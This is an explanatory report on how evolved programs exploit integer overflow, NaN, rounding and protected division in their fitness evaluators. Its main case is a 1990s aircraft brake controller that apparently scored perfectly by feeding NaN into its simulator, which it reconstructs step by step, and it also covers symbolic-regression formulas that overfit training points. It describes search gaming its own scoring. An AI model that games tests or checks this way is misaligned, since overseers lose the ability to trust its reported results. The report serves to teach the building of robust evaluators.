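# Evolved solutions that exploit overflow, rounding and division errors in their fitness tests

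## How evolutionary search scores candidates, and how computer arithmetic goes wrong

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that imitates breeding. A program scores a population of candidate solutions, keeps the better ones, makes altered copies of them and scores those in turn, for as many rounds as computing resources allow. *Genetic Programming* (McDermott and O'Reilly, 2012) lists an antenna used in space, factory schedules and chess-playing programs among the results. Researchers can use this method without knowing how to solve the problem, but they must write code that distinguishes good solutions from bad ones. That code does its arithmetic in the computer's finite number formats.

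Those formats fail in ways that engineers have documented for decades. Integers wrap round, fractions lose digits, and a division by zero may return an answer instead of an error. In ordinary software, these failures usually cause a crash or a wrong figure. In evolutionary search, they can instead give a candidate an excellent score. Such a candidate is called a numerical exploit in this report. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes an aircraft brake controller from the late 1990s that scored almost perfectly by overflowing a calculation in its simulator.

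### The evolutionary loop

Evolutionary search starts with a random population of candidates. The program scores every candidate, selects some as parents, varies them to make children, replaces older candidates with the children, and repeats the process. Lehman and colleagues explain that a program can reproduce a candidate by copying a data structure in memory, and mutate it by randomly changing the structure's elements.

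A toy problem shows the steps. Suppose the task is to find the straight line through the points (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 7). Each candidate is a pair of numbers, a slope and an intercept, and its penalty is the total amount by which the line misses the three heights. Four random candidates might look like this:

| Candidate | Slope | Intercept | Heights at 1, 2 and 3 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
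| A | 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3, 6, 9 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 5, 9, 13 | 12 |

A common way to choose parents is tournament selection. The program draws a few candidates at random and makes the one with the best score a parent. With tournaments of two, a draw of A and D makes A a parent, and a draw of B and C makes B one. The program can then cross the parents, taking the slope from B and the intercept from A, which gives a line with slope 3 and intercept 1. That child has a penalty of 6, which is no improvement. But a small random change to its slope, from 3 to 2.2, lowers the penalty to 1.2, better than any candidate in the table. The right answer, slope 2 and intercept 1, has a penalty of zero, but the program has only the penalties to work from, not the answer itself.

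Tournament selection uses only the order of the scores, so a candidate that is only slightly better than the rest does as well as one that is better by a factor of a million. In a population of 1,000 with tournaments of seven, the best candidate appears in about seven of every thousand tournaments and wins them all. Its line therefore grows roughly sevenfold per generation at first, provided its children inherit whatever made it good. If its advantage comes from an arithmetic fault, candidates that exploit the fault can take over the population within a few generations.

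The toy problem minimises a penalty, while other problems maximise a score, such as distance travelled or tests passed. Mathematically, a minus sign converts one into the other, but different faults help candidates in each case. When the program maximises a score, a candidate benefits from a fault that produces an enormous value. When it minimises a penalty whose ideal value is zero, a candidate benefits from a fault that produces zero or, better still, a negative number that the formula could never produce in exact arithmetic.

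Genetic programming is the branch of evolutionary search whose candidates are computer programs or formulas. The only way to score one is to run it. A candidate can contain its own multiplications and divisions, so the search has far more control over the arithmetic and can produce extreme values that no one thought to try.

### Task, fitness function and evaluator

Discussions of a candidate's "fitness" can easily conflate three things. The task is what the researcher wants. The fitness function is the rule meant to say how good a candidate is. The evaluator is the code that computes the score, along with any simulator or checker it calls.

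Lehman and colleagues use the example of evolving a stable gait for a legged robot, where an intuitive fitness function is the distance the robot walks before it falls. An evaluator might simulate the robot's motion in small time steps, store its position in a variable, test whether it has fallen, and return a number for the distance, which is the only thing selection acts on.

A fitness test can fail in two ways. The fitness function may describe the task poorly, even though the evaluator computes it correctly. If the function rewards distance, for example, a controller can score well by throwing the robot into one long dive instead of walking. The evaluator may also compute a sound fitness function wrongly, as when a simulator mishandles a collision and flings the robot across the room. Lehman and colleagues sort their anecdotes in much the same way, under the headings "misspecified fitness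 functions" and "unintended debugging". They think the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they did select. This is an informed impression rather than a count, since they chose their 32 stories from 90 that researchers sent in.

Specification gaming is the broad term for satisfying a stated or measured objective without doing what its author intended, and it covers both failures. Numerical exploits arise mostly from differences between the fitness function and the evaluator. The formula on paper may be sensible, but the machine computes a slightly different one that agrees with it nearly everywhere.

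### Integers that wrap round

A computer stores an ordinary integer in a fixed number of bits, so only so many values fit. Dive into Systems' *Integer Overflow*, a textbook chapter, compares this to a car's odometer, which has room for only so many digits. With 32 bits there are 4,294,967,296 patterns, and the usual signed format shares them out between −2,147,483,648 and 2,147,483,647. Add 1 to the top value and the result is the bottom one:

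2,147,483,647 + 1 = −2,147,483,648

This is overflow, which happens when a result is too large for its format. Oracle's *Expressions*, a chapter of the specification for the Java programming language, specifies that the machine keeps only the low-order bits of the true sum. In effect, it adds or subtracts 4,294,967,296 until the answer fits.

Wraparound can make a squared error negative, which is impossible in ordinary mathematics. If a candidate misses its target by 50,000, the square is 2,500,000,000. This is too big for a signed 32-bit integer, which will hold −1,794,967,296 instead. A program that minimises error will rank this candidate far above a perfect one, which scores zero. A miss of exactly 65,536 is recorded as zero error, because its square is 4,294,967,296, and the low 32 bits of that number are all zero.

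Java's integer operators do not indicate overflow in any way, according to the Java specification as quoted in the coding rules of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University. But Java does stop with an error when an integer is divided by zero.

In C, according to GNU's guidance page *Basics of Integer Overflow*, unsigned integers wrap reliably, so the largest value plus one is zero. For signed integers, the C standard makes overflow "undefined behavior", which means the program may do anything and can misbehave even before the overflow occurs. Many C programs still assume that signed integers wrap silently. The same evaluator can therefore give different scores under different compiler settings.

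### Floating-point numbers

Most scientific code uses floating point, the computer's version of scientific notation. Since 1985 nearly all of it has followed a standard with the number IEEE 754. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that holds its digits. In the 32-bit format these take 1, 8 and 23 bits. For ordinary values, as Bjorck, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Precision Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the bits stand for

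(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.fraction

with the digits after the point in binary. The number 6.5, for example, is 1.625 × 2². Its sign bit is 0, its stored exponent is 129, and its fraction begins 101, because 1.625 in binary is 1.101.

The representable numbers are closest together near zero, and the gap between neighbours doubles at each power of two. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a toy format of three binary digits, which contains 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75 between 1 and 2, and 4, 5, 6 and 7 between 4 and 8. Real formats follow the same pattern with smaller gaps. The ranges below come from the same survey, and the gaps follow from the number of digits in each format.

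| Format | Gap just above 1 | Largest finite value | Smallest normal value | Smallest positive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 0.001 | 6.55 × 10⁴ | 6.10 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 32-bit | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 × 10³⁸ | 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1.40 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| 64-bit | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.80 × 10³⁰⁸ | 2.23 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | 4.94 × 10⁻³²⁴ |

When a result falls between two representable numbers, the machine has to round. IEEE 754 requires it to act as if it had calculated the exact answer and then rounded it to the nearest representable number, choosing the one with an even last digit in a tie. The difference between the exact result and the stored one is the rounding error. For a single operation on normal values in the 32-bit format, this error is at most about 6 parts in 100 million.

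Tiny errors can still change an answer completely. In the 64-bit format, the numbers around 10¹⁶ are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives back 10¹⁶. As a result, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while the same sum in another order, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1, gives 1. Subtracting nearly equal numbers is the classic danger. The subtraction may be exact, as Boldo and colleagues point out, but if the inputs already contain small errors, those errors may make up most of the result.

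Between zero and the smallest normal value, the standard provides "subnormal" numbers, which have fewer significant digits the smaller they are. Underflow occurs when a result is too close to zero for its format, and the machine rounds it to zero or stores it with reduced accuracy. Handling subnormal numbers takes extra circuitry and time, so some processors depart from the standard and treat them as zero, and others let the programmer switch that behaviour on for speed.

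### Infinity and NaN

IEEE 754 arithmetic never runs out of answers. Higham's *What Is IEEE Standard Arithmetic* (2020) describes it as a closed system, in which every operation produces some value that the format can hold. To make that possible the standard includes positive and negative infinity, and a value with the name NaN, for "not a number". The main cases, with examples in the 64-bit format, are these:

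| Operation | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow | 10²⁰⁰ × 10²⁰⁰ | infinity |
| Underflow | 10⁻²⁰⁰ × 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 0 |
| Nonzero divided by zero | −3 ÷ 0 | −infinity |
| Zero divided by zero | 0 ÷ 0 | NaN |
| Infinity minus infinity | infinity − infinity | NaN |
| Finite number divided by infinity | 5 ÷ infinity | 0 |

Under the default rounding rule, floating-point overflow gives infinity with the appropriate sign. Under some other rules, it gives the largest finite number. It does not give zero or wrap round to a negative number as integer overflow does. A zero can appear one step later, however, because any finite number divided by infinity is zero. Explaining a suspicious zero after an overflow therefore requires knowing which kind of arithmetic was used and what happened after the overflow.

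Overflow can also occur in the middle of a calculation whose final answer is within range. For example, the long side of a right triangle is the square root of x² + y². In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, if the sides are 3 × 10²⁰ and 4 × 10²⁰, the program returns infinity instead of 5 × 10²⁰ because the squares are too large to represent. If the sides are 3 × 10⁻³⁰ and 4 × 10⁻³⁰, the squares round to zero and the program returns zero, so an evaluator that measures distance this way will treat two different points as the same.

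With few exceptions, an arithmetic operation that has NaN as an input returns NaN, so a single NaN in an intermediate step can make the final score NaN. A NaN can also disappear during the calculation. For example, IEEE 754's recommended functions include a version of "minimum" that returns the number when given a number and NaN.

Some early systems stopped when a calculation produced an undefined value. Boldo and colleagues think this was generally a poor decision, since a long computation may produce thousands of useful outputs that would be lost because of one possibly unimportant value. Java's design follows the same reasoning, and its floating-point operators never raise an error. Python's built-in division does raise one when the divisor is zero, though its numerical libraries mostly follow the standard. Carrying on is reasonable for a simulation that a person will inspect, but an evaluator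 inside an evolutionary loop may run millions of times with no one checking the results, and selection will act on whatever it returns.

### Two ways to write a limit test

NaN is unordered with respect to every number, so tests of whether it is less than 5, greater than 5, or at most 5 all return false. It is also not equal to itself. The only standard comparison with NaN that returns true is "not equal", as SEI's *NUM07-J. Do not attempt comparisons with NaN* explains for Java programmers.

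This breaks a habit of thought. For ordinary numbers, "greater than the limit" and "not within the limit" mean the same thing, and a programmer will write whichever comes to mind. For NaN they differ. The C# language standard warns of exactly this in its clause on *Floating-point comparison operators*: when NaN is involved, a comparison is no longer the negation of its opposite. Suppose an evaluator has to penalise any candidate that applies too much force:

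```
force = infinity - infinity                       # the result is NaN
if force > limit: penalty = penalty + 100         # false, so no penalty
unless force <= limit: penalty = penalty + 100    # not within limit, so penalty
```

The second line checks for a violation and accepts NaN, while the third checks for compliance and rejects it. The two tests agree on every ordinary number, so testing with ordinary forces would not show the difference. They also agree on positive infinity, which exceeds any finite limit, so a candidate whose force merely overflows would fail both. To pass the second line's test, the candidate needs one more operation that turns the force into NaN, such as subtracting one infinity from another.

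The Open Source Security Foundation's *pyscg-0018*, a guideline for Python programmers, has a worked example of the same mistake. A package may weigh at most 100 units, and the code rejects any item that would take the total above 100. An item with a weight of NaN passes, and the total becomes NaN. After that no item can fail the test, because NaN plus anything is NaN. Negative infinity also passes, because it is below 100, and the code then accepts an item with the largest finite weight the format can hold. Rewriting the test to reject an item unless the total is within the limit would not have stopped negative infinity. The repaired code rejects NaN, then the infinities, then negative weights, and then checks the limit. A two-sided test that rejects an item unless its weight is at least 0 and the total is at most 100 would exclude all of these in one line.

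SEI's *NUM08-J. Check floating-point inputs for exceptional values*, which has a similar example with a bank balance, describes automatic detection of such flaws as infeasible in the general case. Compilation can also break a correct test. Some compiler options make code faster by assuming that NaN never occurs, which allows the compiler to turn "not within the limit" back into "greater than the limit".

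NaN can also disturb selection, which relies on comparing scores. A typical tournament routine takes the first candidate drawn as the provisional winner and replaces it whenever a later one has a better score. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a candidate whose score is NaN wins if it is drawn first and never wins if it is drawn later.

### Tolerance and interval arithmetic

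Rounding makes exact equality tests unreliable. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3, because none of these decimals has an exact binary form. Two correct programs can also disagree in their last digits because they add the same numbers in a different order, as often happens when many processor cores split a sum. So evaluators usually allow a tolerance, an amount by which a value may miss its target or limit and still pass. For example, a test might accept any answer within 0.000001 of the right one.

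A fitness test rejects correct answers if its tolerance is too small and accepts wrong ones if it is too large. A search will tend to end up at those wrong answers if it gains by doing so. The tolerance also has to suit the size of the quantities involved. A tolerance of 0.000001 is strict for a length of several metres but meaningless for a quantity smaller than 0.000001, because an answer of zero would always pass. A relative tolerance, which is a fixed proportion of the target value, avoids this problem.

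Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper bound for each value instead of a single rounded number. It rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up at every step, so the true value must lie between them. If x lies between 1.4 and 1.5 and y between 0.3 and 0.4, then x − y lies between 1.0 and 1.2. To establish that a quantity is not negative, a program can check that its lower bound is at least zero, and rounding error cannot make a negative quantity pass this check.

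Boldo and colleagues estimate that interval arithmetic roughly doubles the running time. It also sometimes gives a range too wide to be useful, because it does not track which quantities depend on each other. If x lies between 1 and 2, for example, it puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is zero. When an interval includes values on both sides of the test's limit, the result is inconclusive, and the evaluator must either reject the candidate or repeat the calculation with more digits or a better-arranged formula.

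## The aircraft brake controller that scored perfectly by breaking its simulator

Robert Feldt came across the fault in the late 1990s, as a doctoral student at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, while trying to produce many different programs for the same job. Some critical systems run several versions of a program side by side and take a majority vote, so that a mistake in one version does no harm. The vote helps only if the versions fail on different inputs, and programmers with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998), Feldt proposed using genetic programming to write the versions and changing its settings from run to run to make them differ.

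### The braking task

The test problem was to brake aircraft on a runway. An incoming aircraft hooks a cable that runs to two drums of tape, and a computer controls the braking pressure on the drums. Each evolved program ran once for every 10 m of cable and calculated the pressure for the next 10 m from measurements such as the length of cable let out and the speed of the drum. Feldt took most of the requirements from a US Air Force specification. The target distance in the table comes from a later study in Feldt's doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002).

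| Quantity | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Mass of aircraft | 4,000 to 25,000 kg |
| Speed on arrival | 30 to 100 m/s |
| Kinetic energy on arrival | at most 8.81 × 10⁷ joules |
| Stopping point | as near as possible to 275 m, and always before 335 m |
| Force in the cable or tape | at most 360 kN |
| Deceleration of the pilot | at most 2.8 g |
| Force on the aircraft's hook | at most the structural limit for that mass and speed |

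The energy limit rules out the heaviest aircraft at the highest speeds. A 25,000 kg aircraft can arrive at up to 84 m/s, and an aircraft arriving at 100 m/s can weigh up to 17,620 kg.

The job is hard mainly because the program can't measure the aircraft's mass directly. To stop from 100 m/s in 275 m at a constant rate, any aircraft has to decelerate at about 1.9 g, which is well within the pilot's limit. This takes a force of about 320 kN for an aircraft of 17,620 kg, but only 73 kN for one of 4,000 kg. A program that braked the light aircraft with the same force as the heavy one would subject its pilot to about 8 g. A good program therefore has to infer the mass early in the landing from how the aircraft slows down.

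### The simulator and the penalties

Feldt's department already had a simulator of the braking system, and the experiment used a version ported from C to Java. It calculated the aircraft's position, speed and deceleration, and the forces on the equipment, in steps of 62.5 milliseconds. An aircraft at 80 m/s travels 5 m in one step. The model left out the inertia of the hydraulics and the oscillation caused by stretch in the tape.

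After each simulated landing, the evaluator assigned penalties for stopping distance, cable force, hook force and the pilot's deceleration. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt sets out the scheme for stopping distance and describes the other three as similar. If the aircraft ran past 335 m, the program received a basic penalty of 80% of the maximum, plus a guiding penalty of up to 20% that was proportional to the aircraft's speed at that point. The guiding penalty allowed selection to favour a program that nearly stopped the aircraft over one that never braked.

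Half of the settings also included a small linear penalty for stopping in the wrong place, which was zero at the target and rose to 30 at either end of the permitted distance. With a maximum penalty of 1,000, for example, an aircraft that ran off the end added between 800 and 1,000 points to the program's score, and one that stopped at 305 m, halfway between the target and the limit, added 15. The evaluator summed the penalties over all four criteria and 25 test landings, so a perfect program scored zero. Any fault that kept the evaluator from registering a violation therefore improved the score.

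The evolved programs were trees of functions and measurements, interpreted by a Java system called GPSys. They could always use addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The settings determined whether they could also use conditional statements, subroutines, and the sine and exponential functions. Each run had a population of 1,000 and lasted 200 generations, or about five million simulated landings. Feldt chose 16 combinations of settings, ran each five times, and kept the best program from every run. The 80 runs took five days and needed no human attention.

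### Two accounts of the exploit

The 1998 paper warns that the evaluation environment has to be free of errors, because it is used to test every program and is therefore "a single point of failure". The paper does not mention that anything went wrong, so readers had no way to tell that this warning might come from experience.

Four years later, Feldt (2002) reported in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* that the simulator did not correctly handle exceptional values from the controllers. A program that returned NaN at a crucial step could get a perfect score without expending any energy on braking.

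Lehman and colleagues, including Feldt, published the better-known version in 2018. In that version, the simulator miscalculated the force when the aircraft's hook caught the cable. The evolved programs made this force so large that it overflowed and "rolled over" to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, and the programs received a perfect score.

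| | Feldt, 2002 | Lehman and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty value | NaN | a force too large to store |
| Where it arose | in the program's output | in the simulator's force calculation |
| What the simulator did next | registered success with no energy spent | sometimes took the force to be zero |
| Place | the braking system of the 1998 paper, on a runway | an aircraft carrier |

In both accounts, the simulator was at fault, the score was perfect or nearly so, and the exploit appeared quickly, but the arithmetic differs. Smaller details of the 2018 version also fit the original experiment poorly. The 2018 version describes a carrier landing, but the 1998 paper describes a runway and takes its requirements from the Air Force, which has no carriers. The 2018 version also mentions heavy bombers, but the simulated aircraft weighed at most 25,000 kg, about as much as a loaded fighter.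 These discrepancies suggest that some details changed in twenty years of retelling, but they don't show that the story is wrong in substance, and Lehman and colleagues say they checked their anecdotes.

### What Java does with a force that is too large

The simulator ran in Java, which defines arithmetic strictly enough that we can check both accounts against its rules. The 2018 anecdote has "Floating Point Overflow" in its title, but floating-point overflow gives infinity, not zero, and the evaluator would have penalised an infinite force.

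Java's integers wrap round when they overflow, but they rarely land on exactly zero. The result is negative about half the time. A negative force could pass a test for excessive force, but that isn't what the anecdote describes. The simulator would also have had to calculate forces in whole numbers, which would be an odd choice for a mechanical model whose controllers returned floating-point pressures.

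Converting an enormous or infinite floating-point force to an integer would not produce the anecdote's zero either, because Java returns the largest 32-bit integer, 2,147,483,647. But Java converts NaN to zero. An overflow could therefore have led to a recorded force of zero if the calculation had turned infinity into NaN, for example by subtracting one infinite quantity from another, and then stored the result as an integer.

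Compiling through C, which has looser rules, probably played no part in the exploit. Feldt did compile the Java code by way of C to make it faster, but that was for a later study of 435 programs. The 1998 paper lists compilation to native code as something still to investigate.

The 2018 version also has a physical problem. An aircraft with no force on it does not slow down, so it would run past 335 m and the program would receive at least 80% of the maximum penalty for stopping distance. For a perfect score, the simulator would have had to stop the aircraft while recording no force, and the anecdote does not explain how it could. NaN is one possible explanation, because a simulation loop can treat an undefined speed as a standstill.

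### A reconstruction

The code below is a reconstruction of how this could have worked, since the original simulator's code has not been found. It includes only the stopping distance and the pilot's limit. The tests for the cable and the hook would look like the one for the pilot. The constant k converts pressure into force.

```
x = 0;  v = speed on arrival;  peak = 0
while v > 0 and x < 335:
    at each 10 m mark: pressure = output of the evolved program
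    a = k * pressure / mass             # deceleration
    if a > peak: peak = a
    x = x + v * 0.0625                  # new position
    v = v - a * 0.0625                  # new speed

penalty = 0
if x >= 335: penalty = penalty + 800 + guiding
otherwise:   penalty = penalty + linear penalty for stopping at x
if peak > 2.8 g: penalty = penalty + 800 + guiding
```

Suppose an aircraft arrives at 80 m/s and the program applies no pressure for the first 260 m, so the peak deceleration stays at zero. At the 270 m mark the program returns NaN, which makes the deceleration NaN. Greater-than comparisons with NaN are always false, so the new deceleration doesn't replace the old peak of zero. The position advances 5 m to 275 m, and the speed becomes NaN. The loop continues only while the speed is greater than zero, and this comparison is also false, so the loop ends and the evaluator treats the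 aircraft as having stopped exactly on target. Its position is below 335 m, and its linear penalty and peak deceleration are both zero, so the total penalty is zero even though the aircraft never braked.

Other values at the 270 m mark do not work:

| Pressure returned at 270 m | Recorded peak deceleration | Speed after the step | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 at this and every later mark | 0 | 80 m/s | at least 800, for running past 335 m |
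| Enormous but finite | enormous | far below zero | at least 800, for exceeding 2.8 g |
| Infinity | infinity | minus infinity | at least 800, for exceeding 2.8 g |
| NaN | 0 | NaN | 0 |

This would fit three details of the 2002 account: the perfect score, the need to return NaN at a particular step, and the fact that no energy was spent on braking.

The simplest way an evolved program could have produced NaN is by dividing zero by zero, as in (x − x) ÷ (x − x), which has only seven parts and could easily be generated at random. Many genetic programming systems prevent this by making division by zero return a fixed number. If GPSys did so, the program would have needed an overflow first, which is easy to produce with the exponential function that was available in half of the settings.

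Some settings also gave the programs the number of the current 10 m mark. Call it i, and suppose that the count starts from zero and that the arithmetic is 64-bit. Now take the formula

pressure = exp(i × i) − exp(i × i)

At mark 26 (260 m), the exponent is 676 and each term is about 10²⁹³, which is within range, so the difference is zero. At mark 27, the exponent is 729 and each term overflows to infinity, so the difference is NaN. The formula therefore applies no pressure up to 260 m and returns NaN at 270 m, as in the example. The formula is invented, and there is no evidence that anything like it evolved, but it shows that one exploit could both overflow a calculation and return NaN. The "roll-over to zero" would then be a loose description of forces that the simulator never recorded.

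An overflow inside the simulator could have had the same effect. If a program returned an enormous but finite pressure, two terms in the force calculation might have overflowed to infinity, making their difference NaN. This explanation is closer to the 2018 version, but it contradicts Feldt's 2002 statement that the programs themselves returned NaN.

The reconstruction needs several assumptions:

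- The evaluator has to test for violations ("greater than the limit"). If it tested for compliance, NaN would fail.
- The loop has to run while the speed is greater than zero. If it ran until the speed was zero or less, NaN would keep it going for ever.
- The simulator has to update the position before the speed. In the opposite order the position would become NaN as well, and so would the linear penalty and the total. A perfect score would then be possible only in the settings without linear penalties.
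- Nothing may reject NaN before the simulator uses the pressure.

The last assumption is weaker than it looks. A programmer might well have limited the pressure to what the hydraulics could deliver, with a line such as "if pressure > maximum, pressure = maximum". That line stops enormous values and infinity but lets NaN through. Java's built-in minimum function would have let it through too, because it returns NaN if either input is NaN. A limit would also have made it much harder for a program to overflow the simulator's force calculation with a huge pressure. That is another reason to prefer the 2002 account, which Feldt also wrote much closer to the event.

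The exploit could have evolved in stages. In the reconstruction, a program that returned NaN at every mark would "stop" the aircraft within the first few metres. In settings without linear penalties, this would already earn a perfect score. In the others, its penalty would be just under 30 points per landing, or less than 750 over all 25. A program without the exploit that broke one limit on one landing would be penalised at least 800 points. A crude NaN program would therefore beat almost every other program in an early population, and later generations could improve its timing.

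### How Feldt found and repaired the fault

The scores were suspicious because Feldt had expected a difficult problem that would take many generations, yet nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once. According to Lehman and colleagues, attention moved to the simulator because no bug turned up in the evolutionary algorithm. Feldt adds that every program in the population soon used the exploit, so any of them could be examined to find the fault. Feldt traced one simulated landing step by step and easily spotted it.

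Feldt fixed the fault, though the 2002 report does not give the corrected code. He then reviewed the simulation software again for other faults and restarted the experiment. The second review mattered because a search that loses one loophole will use another if there is one.

More testing with the same simulator would not have exposed the fault. After each run, Feldt tested the best program on 10,000 further landings, but the same simulator calculated the results. If it had still handled NaN incorrectly, a program that returned NaN for every aircraft could have passed all 10,000. Majority voting would not have helped either. Feldt wanted programs that failed in different ways, but selection with a faulty evaluator drove every program to the same failure.

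### What honest braking looked like

The 10,000 landings covered 100 masses and, for each mass, 100 speeds up to the energy limit. A program failed a landing if it exceeded any of the limits. These are the results that Feldt published for the 80 programs:

| | Failed landings out of 10,000 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best program | 392 | 96.1% |
| Average of the ten best | 554 | 94.5% |
| Average of all 80 | 1,299 | 87.0% |
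| Worst program | 3,609 | 63.9% |

None of the 80 programs was perfect, even after 200 generations. Feldt concluded in the thesis that the task had been too hard for the evolutionary algorithm. With the fault present, near-perfect programs had appeared almost immediately, and this contrast is the clearest evidence of how much the fault had distorted the scores.

The failures also made physical sense, which is some evidence that the repaired simulator was measuring real braking. With light, fast aircraft, the programs tended to exceed the pilot's limit, as expected of controllers with no good estimate of mass. With heavy, fast aircraft, they overloaded the hook or ran out of tape. A third group of failures occurred in the middle of the range, near the masses and speeds for which the Air Force specification set a hook limit. On 22 of the landings, 79 of the 80 programs failed.

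In a follow-up with 400 programs, Feldt found that many violations of the pilot's limit were slight, and that some programs braked light aircraft more gently but ran out of tape with heavy ones. None broke the cable limit, and Feldt suggested that a weaker and cheaper cable might be strong enough. Such advice depends on the simulator being accurate. Before the repair, the same analysis could have suggested that almost any cable would be strong enough, because the exploit left no force on record.

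The results were modest for the original purpose. Feldt formed all 120 possible groups of three from the ten best programs and took a majority vote in each. In 41 of the groups, the vote failed less often than the group's best member. The largest improvement was from 559 failures to 444. The best programs were too alike and tended to fail on the same difficult landings.

### From a nuisance to a testing method

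By 2002 Feldt was presenting the episode as a strength of evolutionary search. The experiment was not meant to test the simulator, but the search found a fault in it that its developers had missed. Feldt quotes Peter Bentley, a researcher in evolutionary computation, on the "little loopholes that are ruthlessly exploited by evolution". Bentley complained that such bugs never reach publication, and Feldt's own 1998 paper does not mention the simulator fault.

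A search that can find faults by accident should find more when it is designed to look for them. Feldt designed a programmer's workbench on this principle and built a prototype, WiseR, in Ruby. The programmer writes code and states some properties it must have. WiseR then assembles tests from small building blocks and runs them on the code. Building blocks whose tests reveal something new gain "energy", which gives them more chances to multiply and combine.

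The brake experiment selected for good scores, and exploiting the fault was one way to get them. WiseR directly rewards tests that reveal odd behaviour. A test starts with a weight of 10 if it violates one of the stated properties, 9 if it raises an error not seen before, and 1 if it only uses a new input value. The programmer reviews the most novel tests and marks each result as right or wrong, and WiseR adjusts the weights accordingly.

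To demonstrate the WiseR prototype, Feldt took a method that returns the largest item in a list and planted a bug that made it skip the last item. WiseR first produced an empty list, which caused an error and revealed a case the specification had not covered. It then produced the list [−196,424,314, 837,355,386], for which the method returned the wrong number. Later tests mixed numbers with text, which the method could not compare.

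This is weak evidence for evolutionary testing in particular. The planted bug gives a wrong answer for about half of all two-item lists of random numbers, so random testing would have found it almost immediately. Feldt did not compare WiseR with random search, partly because the programmer's involvement makes it hard to define a fair comparison. Feldt also called for experiments on larger tasks.

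Others were already using evolutionary algorithms to generate tests, and some of their results were stronger. In a review of this work, Feldt describes how a team led by Nigel Tracey searched for and found inputs that made a real safety-critical system raise exceptions. The brake programs had done something similar to their simulator, though not on purpose. Lehman and colleagues report that later researchers counted Feldt's papers among the important early works of "search-based software engineering", the field that grew out of such efforts.

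Feldt did not claim that the search could recognise a fault. In the brake experiment, the search had produced a population of programs with perfect scores, and a person had to notice that the scores were too good and trace a landing to find out why. In WiseR, the search proposes tests, and the programmer still decides whether the code, the specification or neither is wrong.

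## Evolved formulas and programs that use division by zero, invalid values and integer overflow

Genetic programming assembles formulas from random parts, so the result of any operation can become the input of any other, and a single undefined value can spoil the whole calculation. Most systems therefore aim for closure, which means that every operation returns a usable number whatever its inputs. Addition, subtraction and multiplication meet this condition unless they overflow, but division also fails when the divisor is zero.

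### Protected division

The standard solution to division by zero is protected division, which comes from John Koza, whose 1992 book established much of the method. It returns 1 if the divisor is zero and the usual quotient otherwise. Other operators need similar rules. In *Robust Symbolic Regression with Affine Arithmetic* (2010), Pennachin, Looks and de Vasconcelos tested a system based on Koza's in which the logarithm of zero is 0 and the logarithm of a negative number ignores the minus sign.

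Researchers have studied these rules mostly in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits data. The evaluator compares each candidate's output with the known values at training points, and selection favours small errors. Researchers then check the winning formula on test points that the search did not use.

The formula x ÷ (x − x) has no value in ordinary mathematics, but under Koza's rule it equals 1 for every x. A candidate formula can therefore produce the constant 1 from its input alone, and 2 by adding two copies of the expression. This is harmless as long as everyone who uses the formula also uses the rule, but a reader who types it into a spreadsheet will get an error.

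Published papers can leave out small details that greatly affect results. Daida, Ampy and colleagues (1999), in *Challenges with Verification, Repeatability, and Meaningful Comparison in Genetic Programming*, ran one system on an easy problem 600 times with random constants between −1 and 1, and another 600 times with constants between −1,000 and 1,000. The narrow range produced 219 perfect solutions and the wide range produced 3. More than a third of the relevant papers at the previous year's conference had not reported the range.

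The formula (x − x) ÷ (x − 3) does more damage than a free constant. It equals 0 everywhere except at x = 3, where zero divided by zero returns 1. Adding half of this term to a candidate formula raises its answer by 0.5 at x = 3 and changes nothing elsewhere. A candidate with one such term for each training point could match all the training data and be useless between those points. Dick (2017) writes in *Interval Arithmetic and Interval-Aware Operators for Genetic Programming* that evolution often exploits the details of protected operators to fit the training data, and that the resulting formulas do badly on other points.

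In these examples, the evaluator does the arithmetic correctly under a rule that the researcher chose, and it reports the correct error at each training point. The weakness is that the fitness function measures error only at those points.

### Spikes between the training points

Ordinary division allows a similar trick without any special rule. Suppose the training points are at x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a candidate fits them all except that it is 0.5 too low at x = 3. Adding the term 0.001 ÷ (x − 2.998) corrects the error and barely affects the other five points:

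| x | Value of the added term |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.001 |
| 2.9979 | −10 |
| 2.998 | 1, by Koza's rule |
| 2.99801 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.001 |

The mean squared error at the training points falls from about 0.04 to 0.0000004, so selection strongly favours the new candidate. But near 2.998, its output approaches minus infinity on one side and plus infinity on the other. Koza's rule does not prevent this, because it changes the value only at exactly 2.998.

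Testing can easily miss the spike. The term's absolute value exceeds 1 only within 0.001 of 2.998, so there is about a two-in-three chance that 1,000 random test points between 0 and 5 will all fall outside that range.

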